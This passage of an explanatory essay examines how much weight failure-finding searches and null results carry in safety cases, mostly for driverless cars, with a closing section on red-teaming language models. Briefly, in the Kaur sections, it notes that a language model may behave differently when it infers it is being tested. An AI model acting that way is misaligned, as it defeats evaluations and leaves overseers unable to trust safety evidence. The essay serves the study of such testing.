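Refuting the claim also requires premises. The simulator must model the crossing accurately, the car must have had time to stop, and the car must be able to get into that situation in real traffic. But these premises concern a single event, so the developer can check them, for example by repeating the crossing on a test track with a dummy in a dark coat. Supporting the claim after run two, however, requires premises about all the crossings the search left out.

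The asymmetry depends on the wording of the claim. A single collision does not refute "at most one collision per million kilometres", and several usually don't either if the car has driven far enough. A developer could keep run one from refuting a safety case by replacing "every pedestrian" with a rate, but would then need evidence about the rate, which neither run provides.

The table gives the main claims and defeaters for the two runs.

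| Claim | Defeater | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Run one: the car stops for every crossing pedestrian it could have stopped for | The car hit pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk | The same crossing on a track, with the real camera |
| Run two: the repair removed the three weaknesses | The developer tested the repair in the same simulator it used to find them | New crossings, some with a real camera, that the repair team has not seen |
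| Run two: few weaknesses remain in this scenario | The search may be bad at finding them | A positive control, meaning a car with a known weakness for the search to find |
| Run two: the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians | The scenario contained no wheelchairs, and the score ignored unnecessary braking | Traffic data, new parameters and a second search with another score |

Finding a failure can also expose a gap in the reasoning. UL Standards & Engagement describes a presentation in which Koopman split the task of avoiding pedestrians into manoeuvring around detected pedestrians and stopping if that is impossible. If a developer used only these two as sub-claims, both could be true of the car in run one, and it would still hit the pedestrian at dusk because the detector never reported anyone. The argument needs a third sub-claim, that the car detects pedestrians in time, and passed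 tests would not have revealed that it was missing.

### Repairing until the tests pass

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that fixing the problem after a failed test and running the test again leads to what the software tester Boris Beizer called the "pesticide paradox". A system that engineers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

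Suppose the car has 100 weaknesses at crossings, but the search can find only 20 because the other 80 depend on things the simulator leaves out. The developer repairs the car until the search finds nothing. The car still has the other 80 weaknesses, and more simulations of the same kind would not find them.

Run two did not repeat the tests from run one, because the optimiser reacted to the repaired car and chose new tests around its new near misses. A fixed test suite cannot do this, so run two is better evidence than a replay of the 40 collisions. But both runs used the same scenario, simulator, parameters and score, so neither could find the 80 weaknesses.

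If the developer retrains the detector on images from the simulator, the detector may also learn how that simulator draws dark cloth. It could then pass run two without getting better at recognising real coats. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call training on safety validation data a bad practice that can happen by mistake.

Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a developer who fixes defects found in simulation needs additional simulation input to validate the new design. For the braking car, this could mean a second simulator, another search algorithm or crossings reconstructed from accident reports. The developer would learn more from a null result in one of these than from a third run with the old settings.

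The three authors point out that simulation saves a developer from waiting for a known rare event to occur on the road, but does not reveal which rare events matter. Observing those still takes as many road miles as before, although human-driven cars can collect much of the data.

### A heavy tail of rare triggers

Koopman's other objection is that even a successful repair may achieve little. A car's triggering conditions have a heavy tail if many rare ones together cause a large share of the risk. Koopman and Wagner argue that, in this case, a developer who has fixed every known hazardous scenario may still be unable to afford to find enough unknown ones to be confident in the car.

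Consider three invented cars, each of which fails four times per million kilometres. Each drives 10 million kilometres, and its developer then perfectly repairs every weakness that caused a failure. A trigger that causes r failures per kilometre has a probability of e^(−rT) of causing none over a distance T, so the expected failure rate after the repairs is

Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT).

| Car | Triggers | Failures per million km from each | Total before repairs | Total after repairs |
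|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few common triggers | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Heavy tail | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 4 | 3.98 |
| Mixture | 5 common, 5,000 rare | 0.4 and 0.0004 | 4 | 2.03 |

All three developers see about 40 failures. In the first car, these have about ten causes, and fixing them removes 98% of the risk. In the second, nearly every failure has a different cause, and about 40 successful repairs remove less than half a percent of the risk. The third car could be the most misleading, because the first round of repairs halves the failure rate, but another 10 million kilometres and another round of perfect repairs would only reduce it from 2.03 to 1.98.

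The tail may not be this heavy for real cars, but in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects it to be heavy because unusual situations include new combinations of ordinary things. A car must respond differently to a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign than to a construction worker holding up a stop sign, although a person, a pole and a sign are all familiar. Just 100 ordinary features form 161,700 different groups of three. But most of these will make no difference to the driving, and Koopman does not measure how many do.

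The strongest reply is that one repair can deal with many triggers. A camera that works better in low light helps with dark coats, unlit bicycles and animals at dusk. If each of the 40 repairs to the heavy-tailed car removed 100 triggers, its failure rate would fall from 4 to about 2.4. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for.

A search can also help if its parameters include the rare condition, since an optimiser can run a thousand tests of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in one night. A developer can also avoid some rare conditions by restricting where and when the car drives. Koopman thinks developers need to find enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, but not every one. He expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

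### Indicators that a claim is false

UL 4600's main tool for checking a safety case after release is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) contrasts SPIs with ordinary evidence, which supports a claim and which developers mostly collect before an assessment.

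Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations, measure safety outcomes directly. Leading indicators, such as the perception system's failure rate, may predict those outcomes. A developer can measure leading indicators in simulation and later compare them with values measured on the road.

A claim about the braking car might be that it detects pedestrians in time to stop in all but one in 10,000 crossings. The indicator would be the share of crossings in which the car first detects the pedestrian too late to stop. Suppose the simulations predicted one late detection in 20,000 crossings, and the fleet records one in 2,000. The claim is then false, even if nobody has been hurt because pedestrians stepped back in time. The simulations also underestimated the rate of late detections by a factor of ten, which is a reason to trust other results from the same simulator less.

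According to Wagner and Carlan, the car should satisfy all its SPIs at release, but confidence in them is still low because there is little data. A violation in operation should lead to a remedy, and potentially to grounding the fleet while the developer finds the cause.

Unknown triggers need their own indicator. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes counting surprises, meaning gaps in the requirements or things in the outside world that the team did not know about. An ordinary software bug is not a surprise, because the team knew what the software was supposed to do. Not every takeover by a safety driver is a surprise either.

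The method borrows from software reliability growth modelling, in which engineers plot the bugs they find each week and estimate how many more they would find with further testing. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur that often after release. An hourly rate is very unlikely if the team has seen none in 100,000 hours. Koopman notes that the team has to be looking for surprises, including harmless ones, and that the mathematical models rest on significant assumptions. The rate can also rise because the world has changed, even if the car is as good as before.

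The number of triggers seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven, estimates the failure rate from triggers not yet seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because a trigger with failure rate r causes exactly one failure over a distance T with probability rTe^(−rT), and dividing this by T gives re^(−rT), the same expression as in the formula for the risk left after repairs. For the heavy-tailed car, the estimate is about 40 failures in 10 million kilometres, or four per million, so the developer could tell from the test drive that the repairs would achieve almost nothing. The estimate does not work for run one, because the optimiser determines how often the run returns to a trigger.

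Surprises after release also test the claims the developer made before it. Suppose the safety case for the braking car states that unknown triggers cause at most 0.1 failures to brake per million kilometres, and cites run two as support. If the claim is true, the fleet should average at most one such failure over 10 million kilometres. If it has five, each with a trigger nobody had listed, the claim is almost certainly false, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have five or more only 0.4% of the time. The developer should then also doubt the argument from run two to the claim, and give the next null result less weight unless the search has changed.

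If the car encountered no surprises over the same distance, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3 per million kilometres. Even this bound assumes that the car records its failures, and it probably would not record a failure to detect a pedestrian.

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 also covers field monitoring, but its analysis starts from an event. The developer looks for the trigger and the functional insufficiency behind the event, then decides whether the risk is still reasonable. With an SPI, the developer has already linked the metric to a claim and committed to a threshold, which makes poor results harder to explain away. An SPI does not identify the cause of those results, so a developer needs the ISO analysis as well.

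### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner start from the problem that a developer cannot be confident a driverless car is safe until a large fleet has driven a long way, but should not release a large fleet without that confidence.

They illustrate the problem with a very ambitious test programme: 100 million miles of recorded road data, 10 billion simulated miles based on that data, and 10 million miles of road tests to check the simulations. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Simulating more miles from the same data does not help, because an event missing from the data will usually be missing from the simulations too. If there are many such events, the car will meet one far more often than once every 100 million miles.

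Their proposal, "positive trust balance", lets a developer release a car that it expects to be safe enough, even while that expectation is still very uncertain. In return, the developer must do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable, follow rigorous engineering practices, use SPIs to learn from operation, and maintain a strong safety culture. The developer can start with a small pilot fleet. It must respond to near misses without waiting for crashes, because near misses are usually more common and so reduce the uncertainty with less harm.

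This gives search-based testing a realistic role. Run two could contribute to the expectation that the car is safe enough, and the fleet would then test that expectation. However, other road users bear the risk in the meantime, and a company under commercial pressure might release a poor car with a promise to fix it later. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule out lowering the initial safety goals on the promise of later fixes. But whether a company keeps to this depends on its safety culture, which is much harder for an assessor to measure than a collision rate.

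They wrote this in 2020, when the preliminary version of ISO 21448 had just gained a section on field monitoring. They considered it consistent with their approach, but wanted a more explicit connection between what the developer knows at release and what it will learn from the field. Under positive trust balance, the monitoring plan is part of the justification for releasing the car, so a developer who abandons the plan loses that justification.

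### Simulation in published safety cases

Wagner and Carlan apply positive trust balance in the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, a template from the consultancy Edge Case Research for safety cases that comply with UL 4600. Its top claim is that "the autonomous driver is safe enough" for its ODD. Three groups of claims support this: the organisation is trustworthy, the engineering is rigorous, and the company operates the cars safely.

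Simulation supports the engineering claims, along with much other evidence. For each hazard, the developer draws a fault tree, which shows how causes combine to produce the hazard, and estimates how often each cause occurs. Measurements from simulation and road testing refine these estimates. The developer expects to correct them after release by comparing them with the fleet's data, and treats a statistical difference as a problem to resolve.

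In this framework, the 40 collisions from run one would help the developer draw the fault tree because they reveal causes such as dark clothes at dusk, but they could not supply the frequencies. Run two would count as one test result among many. The safety case should link to the version of the car the developer tested, so that a software update prompts a review of the claims.

The developers Aurora and Waymo have published their own frameworks. As Wagner and Carlan describe them, Aurora argues that the car drives proficiently, fails safely, copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and keeps improving, and that the company is trustworthy. Waymo aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk in the hardware, behavioural and operational layers. It measures its SPIs using both simulated and actual performance, and rechecks its estimate of residual risk after release. Both frameworks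 also use test results to support broader claims, and oblige the developer to keep checking those claims.

These published frameworks give the structure of an argument without most of the evidence. A reader can learn that Waymo uses simulation in its SPIs, but not how many failures a search found in a given version or how the company decided it had searched enough.

### Waymo and the school buses

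Waymo discovered in 2025 that its driverless cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights, since children may be crossing. The cars slowed or stopped, then drove on too early.

The company explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and make it drive on. The older features caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

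Waymo's field monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. No police citation had prompted the discovery. Engineers identified the cause in October. After what the report calls "successful validation", Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The report mentions 12 citations and no collisions, but does not describe the validation tests.

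Waymo was confident in the repair. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district had already complained that five violations occurred after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that it had resolved the issue, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those violations are weak evidence against the repair because some of the cars may not have received the update by then.

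An incident on 12 January 2026 is harder to dismiss. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

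The trigger was again a stopped school bus, but the failure had a different cause. The November repair addressed a car that drives on to avoid blocking the bus. Even if that repair had worked perfectly and passed every test, the car would still have driven past the bus in January. The January incident therefore refutes the claim parents care about, that "the car stays stopped for school buses", but not the narrower claim that "the car no longer drives on to avoid blocking a school bus".

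The incident also shows a limit in the scope of UL 4600, whose third edition covers the car's response to commands from human teleoperators and supervisors but excludes safety credit for the humans themselves. Remote advice is close to that limit, so a developer who relied on the standard alone might have examined how the car reacts to an answer but not how often the answers are wrong. Koopman regards remote assistants as essential to current robotaxis, and lists mistakes that the car cannot correct among the main dangers.

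Five human drivers in Austin passed the same bus that morning. When Waymo's safety board decided on the recall, it reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A claim that Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers could be true even if the cars keep breaking the law. A developer should decide before release whether the claim is "better than human drivers" or "stops for every school bus", because the two claims need different SPI thresholds.

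The problem continued, and the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Koopman cites a Wired story about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not establish that the remedy failed, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour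 des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. To judge the improvement, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met, and how many they passed, before and after the repair.

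## What a search that finds nothing shows

Waymo has not described the tests it used to validate the school-bus repair, so an outsider cannot tell how likely they were to reveal a remaining fault, and it is hard to decide how much weight to give the result. Run two has the same problem. The weight of its null result depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if the repaired braking car had still been dangerous.

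### From "no collision found" to "few remain"

The developer can conclude that few hazardous scenarios remain only if the search could reach the hazardous scenarios, the simulator reproduces them, the score registers a failure when it happens, and the search would probably have found one within its budget.

Testers can only search a space that somebody has defined, which is why run two could not find the car's problem with wheelchair users. Böhme (2018) makes the same point in *STADS* about fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it crash. A tester's conclusions from a fuzzing run apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, just as an ecologist learns nothing from a net about insects smaller than its mesh.

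Evidence about what the search space leaves out has to come from outside the search. The developer could take 200 pedestrian emergencies from accident files and try to recreate each one with the simulator's parameters. If ten can't be recreated, the developer can use them to identify missing parameters and estimate that roughly 5% of such emergencies lie outside the space.

The simulator may also miss a failure that would occur on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider this much worse than the opposite error, a simulated failure that would never happen on the road. They propose checking whether the simulator gives nearly the same failure rate as the road. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%), and 2,000 comparable simulations produce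 45 (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The figure just exceeds 95% only after the engineers improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two similar rates can come from very different failures. The check is also weak for rare events. Five hundred real crossings will usually contain no collision, so a simulator that never shows one would match their collision rate. For run two, it would be more useful to repeat some simulated crossings on a track with a dummy. The developer should include some crossings in which the simulated car barely stopped and some that looked easy, in case the simulator makes them easier than they really are.

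The score is the easiest of the four to check. The developer can stage 50 simulated contacts, including glancing ones and ones that touch only a pushed bicycle, and count how many the code flags. This check does not cover hazards that nobody defined as failures, such as unnecessary braking.

That leaves the search itself. For independent tests, Zhao and colleagues write the probability of finding nothing as

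P(no failure found) = Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the number of tests in logical scenario i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them reveals a failure. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 tests equally over 20 logical scenarios, and the car fails in 0.2% of the tests of just one of them. The 500 tests in that scenario have a 37% chance of missing the problem. If all 10,000 had gone there, the chance would have been about two in a billion, but nobody knew where to look. A steered search is supposed to do better than an equal spread. Its tests are not independent, though, so the formula cannot show whether it does.

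Some doubt about the premises will remain, and it can matter more than the search. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put a limit on the probability of an accident by adding up two cases:

p × q_L + (1 − p) × q_H.

Here p is the probability that the safety argument is right, q_L is the claimed failure probability, and q_H is the worst plausible failure probability if the argument is wrong. For an aircraft with a claimed limit of one in a billion, 99% confidence in the argument and a worst case of one in 1,000, the result is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

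Suppose the braking car's developer is 95% sure of an argument that the car fails in at most one in a million crossings, and thinks it could fail in one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The limit is then 51 failures per million crossings. A far more thorough search that supported a rate of one in ten million would lower the limit only to 50. The developer would gain more from the track tests if they reduced the 5% doubt.

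### The weight of a null result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a null result should change an assessor's mind. The paper is about language models, but the formula applies to any search. It compares two hypotheses: the system is unsafe (H₁) or acceptable (H₀). Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. The search then finds nothing with probability 1 − q₁ if the system is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule,

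odds that the system is unsafe = earlier odds × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the null result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer it is to 0, the more strongly the result supports safety.

If a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe cars and 10% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio for a null result is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A null result therefore divides any assessor's odds that the car is unsafe by nine. An assessor who began at a probability of 50% moves to 10%, and one who began at 90% moves to 50%, so the two still disagree about the car.

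If the search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe cars and 85% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. The first assessor's probability that the car is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Someone who knew only the 90% figure could not tell these two cases apart.

A search can have a q₀ of 85% without making mistakes, because an acceptance criterion allows some failures. Even an acceptable car fails in some crossing, and a strong optimiser may well find that failure. Such a search is excellent for finding things to repair. But if it finds failures about equally often in cars that meet the criterion and cars that do not, neither finding a failure nor finding none helps much to tell the two apart.

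q₀ therefore depends on the claim. For the narrower claim that the car has no weakness left in this scenario, an "acceptable" car has none, so the search can report a failure only by a false alarm. If that happens 1% of the time and q₁ is still 0.9, the ratio is about 1/10. A null result can thus be good evidence that the car has no weakness left in this scenario, even when it is poor evidence that the residual risk is acceptable.

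Kaur sets the required ratio by how bad each error is. If releasing an unsafe car is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the car only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start even and each independent null result has a ratio of 1/9, two results lower the odds to 1 to 81, which is not enough, and a third lowers them to 1 to 729, which is.

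### One campaign is one trial

The easiest mistake to make in this calculation is to count dependent tests as independent trials. Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign, such as run two, as one trial, because each test depends on the ones before it. An expert who sends a language model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has likewise run only one trial.

If the developer ignores this and treats run two as 10,000 independent trials, each with a 0.1% chance of hitting an unsafe car's weakness, the calculated chance of missing it every time is one in 22,000. The real chance may be much higher, because the optimiser may find a near miss at noon, use its whole budget on crossings at noon and never test any at dusk. If that happens in one campaign out of ten, the chance of missing the weakness is 10%. A bigger budget can help, because a longer campaign is more likely to move on to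 other times of day, but it does so by raising q₁ within a single trial.

The developer must start again from a different random seed, with nothing carried over, to get a second trial. Even then, repetition adds limited evidence because both campaigns share the blind spots of the same simulator and score. Suppose that 5% of unsafe cars have only weaknesses that the simulator cannot show, and that each campaign detects 94.7% of the others, which makes q₁ 0.9 overall. With q₀ at 0.1, five fully independent null results would divide the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049. With the shared blind spot, five null results divide them by about 12, compared with 9 for the first alone.

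### Positive controls

The log of run two contains neither q₁ nor q₀. To measure q₁, the developer needs positive controls, which are cars with known weaknesses. Engineers could plant a fault in each of 20 copies of the braking software. For example, they could train the detector in one copy without pictures of dark coats and delay the brake signal in another. A separate team that does not know the faults would then run the whole search on each copy with the settings of run two. Each search counts as one trial, so the 20 trials take 200,000 simulations.

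If the search exposes 18 of the 20 faults, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If q₀ is 0.1, a null result could divide the odds by anywhere from 2.8 to 73.

Kaur considers q₀ harder to measure, because measuring it requires systems already known to be acceptable. Where nobody can estimate q₀, an upper limit on it gives a cautious figure for the weight of the null result. Suppose the developer has 20 acceptable cars, and the search finds a failure in two of them. The upper limit on q₀ is then 32%. With the lower limit of 68% on q₁, the null result divides the odds by only about two. The developer needs all forty controls, which take a lot of work, to justify even that factor.

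Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. An engineer who removes every dark coat from the training data creates a large, simple weakness. Run one missed the weaknesses left in the repaired car, so they are probably harder for the same kind of search to find. Suppose 15 of the planted faults were crude and five were subtle, and the search found all the crude ones but only three of the subtle ones. If the remaining weaknesses resemble the subtle faults, q₁ is nearer 0.6, and the null result divides the odds by 2.25 instead of nine.

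Faults found by other means make better controls. The developer could keep old software versions whose weaknesses appeared on the road, or reproduce faults from other manufacturers' recalls. But even a realistic control helps only if the search works as well on the real target as on the control. Kaur warns that a language model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it, in which case a q₁ measured on a control is too high.

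### A search compared with a proof

A null result would need no estimate of q₁ if the search covered every case. Böhme contrasts a fuzzer with a verifier, which proves that no input violates the specification if it finishes without finding a counterexample.

For a bounded space and a simple model, such a proof can be short. Suppose a car responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, it needs 16.6 metres to stop. Its stopping distance increases with speed, so it can also stop within 16.6 metres from every lower speed, including those nobody has tested.

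Simulations can also sometimes complete a proof. Suppose the developer proves that changing the car's speed by 1 km/h never changes the gap to the pedestrian by more than 20 centimetres, and then simulates every whole-number speed from 20 to 50 km/h. Any speed in between is within 0.5 km/h of a tested speed, so its gap is at most 10 centimetres smaller than the gap at that tested speed. If the car stopped with more than 10 centimetres to spare in all 31 simulations, it cannot hit the pedestrian at any speed in that range.

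Run two has no such link between tested and untested crossings. The link would be hard to prove, because a neural network can detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in a nearly identical one, so the gap can drop from three metres to zero. The developer would also need to run 28.6 million simulations to cover five parameters at 31 values each.

A proof also applies only to the model it uses. If the road is wet and the car brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and the short proof above doesn't show that it will stop before reaching the pedestrian. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar problem with an adaptive cruise control. The researchers used a simplified model to calculate a set of starting conditions from which the car should be safe. When they tested this set with a more realistic model, failures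 appeared in a small region near its edge.

DNV's remedy is to search for the failure region, then use importance sampling to put an upper limit on the probability of failure. The company stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough. The limit is still more useful than "we found no failures", because an assessor can challenge each assumption.

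### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Positive controls require extra campaigns. Fuzzing researchers have instead tried to use a campaign's own results to estimate how much it has missed, with the same Good–Turing estimate as for the heavy-tailed car.

Böhme treats each test as an animal caught in a survey and each kind of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test reveals a new species is about f₁/n. If no test has crashed the program, a crash would also be a new species, so its probability should be no higher than f₁/n.

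Suppose a tester draws 10,000 crossings at random, sees no collisions, and sorts the crossings by what the car did. If 12 kinds of behaviour occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next crossing shows something new is about 0.12%. This is also a rough ceiling on the chance of a collision. If the tests are independent, the formula for the failure-free distance gives a lower ceiling of 0.03% at 95% confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the tester has seen most of what the car does.

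Both figures refer to the distribution the tester drew the crossings from, which may not match real traffic. Such a mismatch matters less in security testing, because an attacker can use a fuzzer too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests estimating the probability that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer, and no more resources, finds a vulnerability the assessor missed. A certificate could then include the estimate and the conditions under which it holds.

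The method assumes that the probability of each species stays roughly constant during the campaign. Greybox fuzzers, the most widely used kind in recent years, violate this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it, which makes nearby code easier to reach. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. In one of Böhme's runs, on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3%.

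Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that they became more accurate as the campaigns went on. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimated the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below the allowed risk might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk. The estimate is too low because it averages over all tests so far, and by the end of the campaign the fuzzer is better at reaching errors than it was on average.

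Corrections exist, but they are not very accurate yet. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared estimators on eight programs. Even in unguided fuzzing, the Good–Turing estimate was usually too high, because one test can reach a thousand new pieces of code at once. In their example, 1,021 pieces of code were each reached by only one of 100 tests, which gives an estimated probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reached any of these pieces. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. This method reduced the median error to about a fifth.

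In greybox fuzzing, one earlier correction gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error in a safety argument. Another correction makes a separate estimate for each stored input and averages them by how often the fuzzer picks each one. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and those from Lee and Böhme's version about 33 times too high. An assessor could accept such overestimates as cautious, but would then reject many systems that are good enough.

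In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues split a campaign into stretches and shuffle the tests within each one, so that the distribution no longer changes along the stretch. They then extrapolate from these stretches. On week-long campaigns, their forecasts had less than a tenth of the error of a standard method for four of five programs. But the forecasts are of how fast the fuzzer will reach new code, which is only indirectly related to the risk of an error.

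Researchers also disagree about whether a tester can wait for the bias to fade. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a proposed signal that it has faded, which is that the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. They will use artificial programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach. They note that the bias might level off or grow again late in a campaign.

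None of these corrections was designed for a driving simulator, so a developer who wants a discovery estimate for the braking car should draw a separate random sample of crossings and exclude the optimiser's tests from it.

### Kaur's boundary for rare harms

Kaur also applies the likelihood ratio to benchmarks, which are fixed lists of test prompts, and calculates how rare a harm can be before a clean result stops being informative. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to a share p of the prompts, and an acceptable model to half that share. If the n prompts are independent trials, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

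Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2).

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, because an unsafe model is then more likely to produce one. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so a 50% probability that the model is unsafe falls only to 44%.

Setting Λ equal to a target τ and solving for n gives n ≈ −2 ln(τ)/p. Kaur calculates these sample sizes:

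| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur then assumes that no tester can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Within that budget, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. The paper's first theorem is that some feasible benchmark can do this when p is above that boundary, and its second is that none can when p is below it, however varied the prompts. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

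The theorems follow from their assumptions, so the boundary is only as reliable as those assumptions. One is that the model has either the unsafe rate or exactly half of it, though a real model could have any rate. If the acceptable rate were 90% of the unsafe rate instead of half, the boundary would be five times higher. The harm rates are also assumed. Nobody has reliable figures for them, so Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary.

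The prompts are probably not independent, because benchmark authors often write many variants of one prompt. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, they would provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. The limit of 100,000 prompts could be too low, since software can generate far more. If ten million of them were independent, the boundary would drop to about one in 7 million.

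For common harms, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, but this conclusion needs care. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe model should give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three. A single harmful answer therefore also favours the acceptable model, though less strongly than none would. Only unsafe rates between about 0.13% and 0.27% make one harmful answer count against the model and a clean result count more strongly in its favour. At any rate, however low or high, one reproducible harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, and no clean result can rule that possibility out.

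The boundary for fixed prompts does not directly apply to a good adaptive search. A campaign with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1 provides as much evidence in one trial as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. A more sensitive judge can also help. If it counts borderline answers as failures, failures become more common, so finding none is stronger evidence. Similarly, a driving search that found no gap under half a metre would be better evidence than one that found no collision.

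According to Kaur, the boundary would move if adaptive searches could find rarer harms with a less than proportional increase in effort. With independent prompts, a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find. In the ideal case, a search that could rule out half of the remaining space with each test would find a one-in-a-million failure in 20 tests. An optimiser that follows near misses to a collision has a little of this advantage, since the size of the gap indicates where to search next. Whether a language model's harmless answers give a similar clue to its rarest harmful ones is an open question. Kaur suspects that a model that recognises tests and adopts one strategy for all of them would make the problem harder, because further tests would mostly reveal the same strategy, but admits that this is not a proof.

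## How language-model safety cases use automated red-teaming

Developers of large language models use automated red-teaming to support three claims: that a model cannot cause a particular harm, that its safeguards stop people from misusing it, and that it does not misbehave when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Finding failures and finding none count differently as evidence for each claim, so a report of no failures means little unless the developer states which claim it is meant to support.

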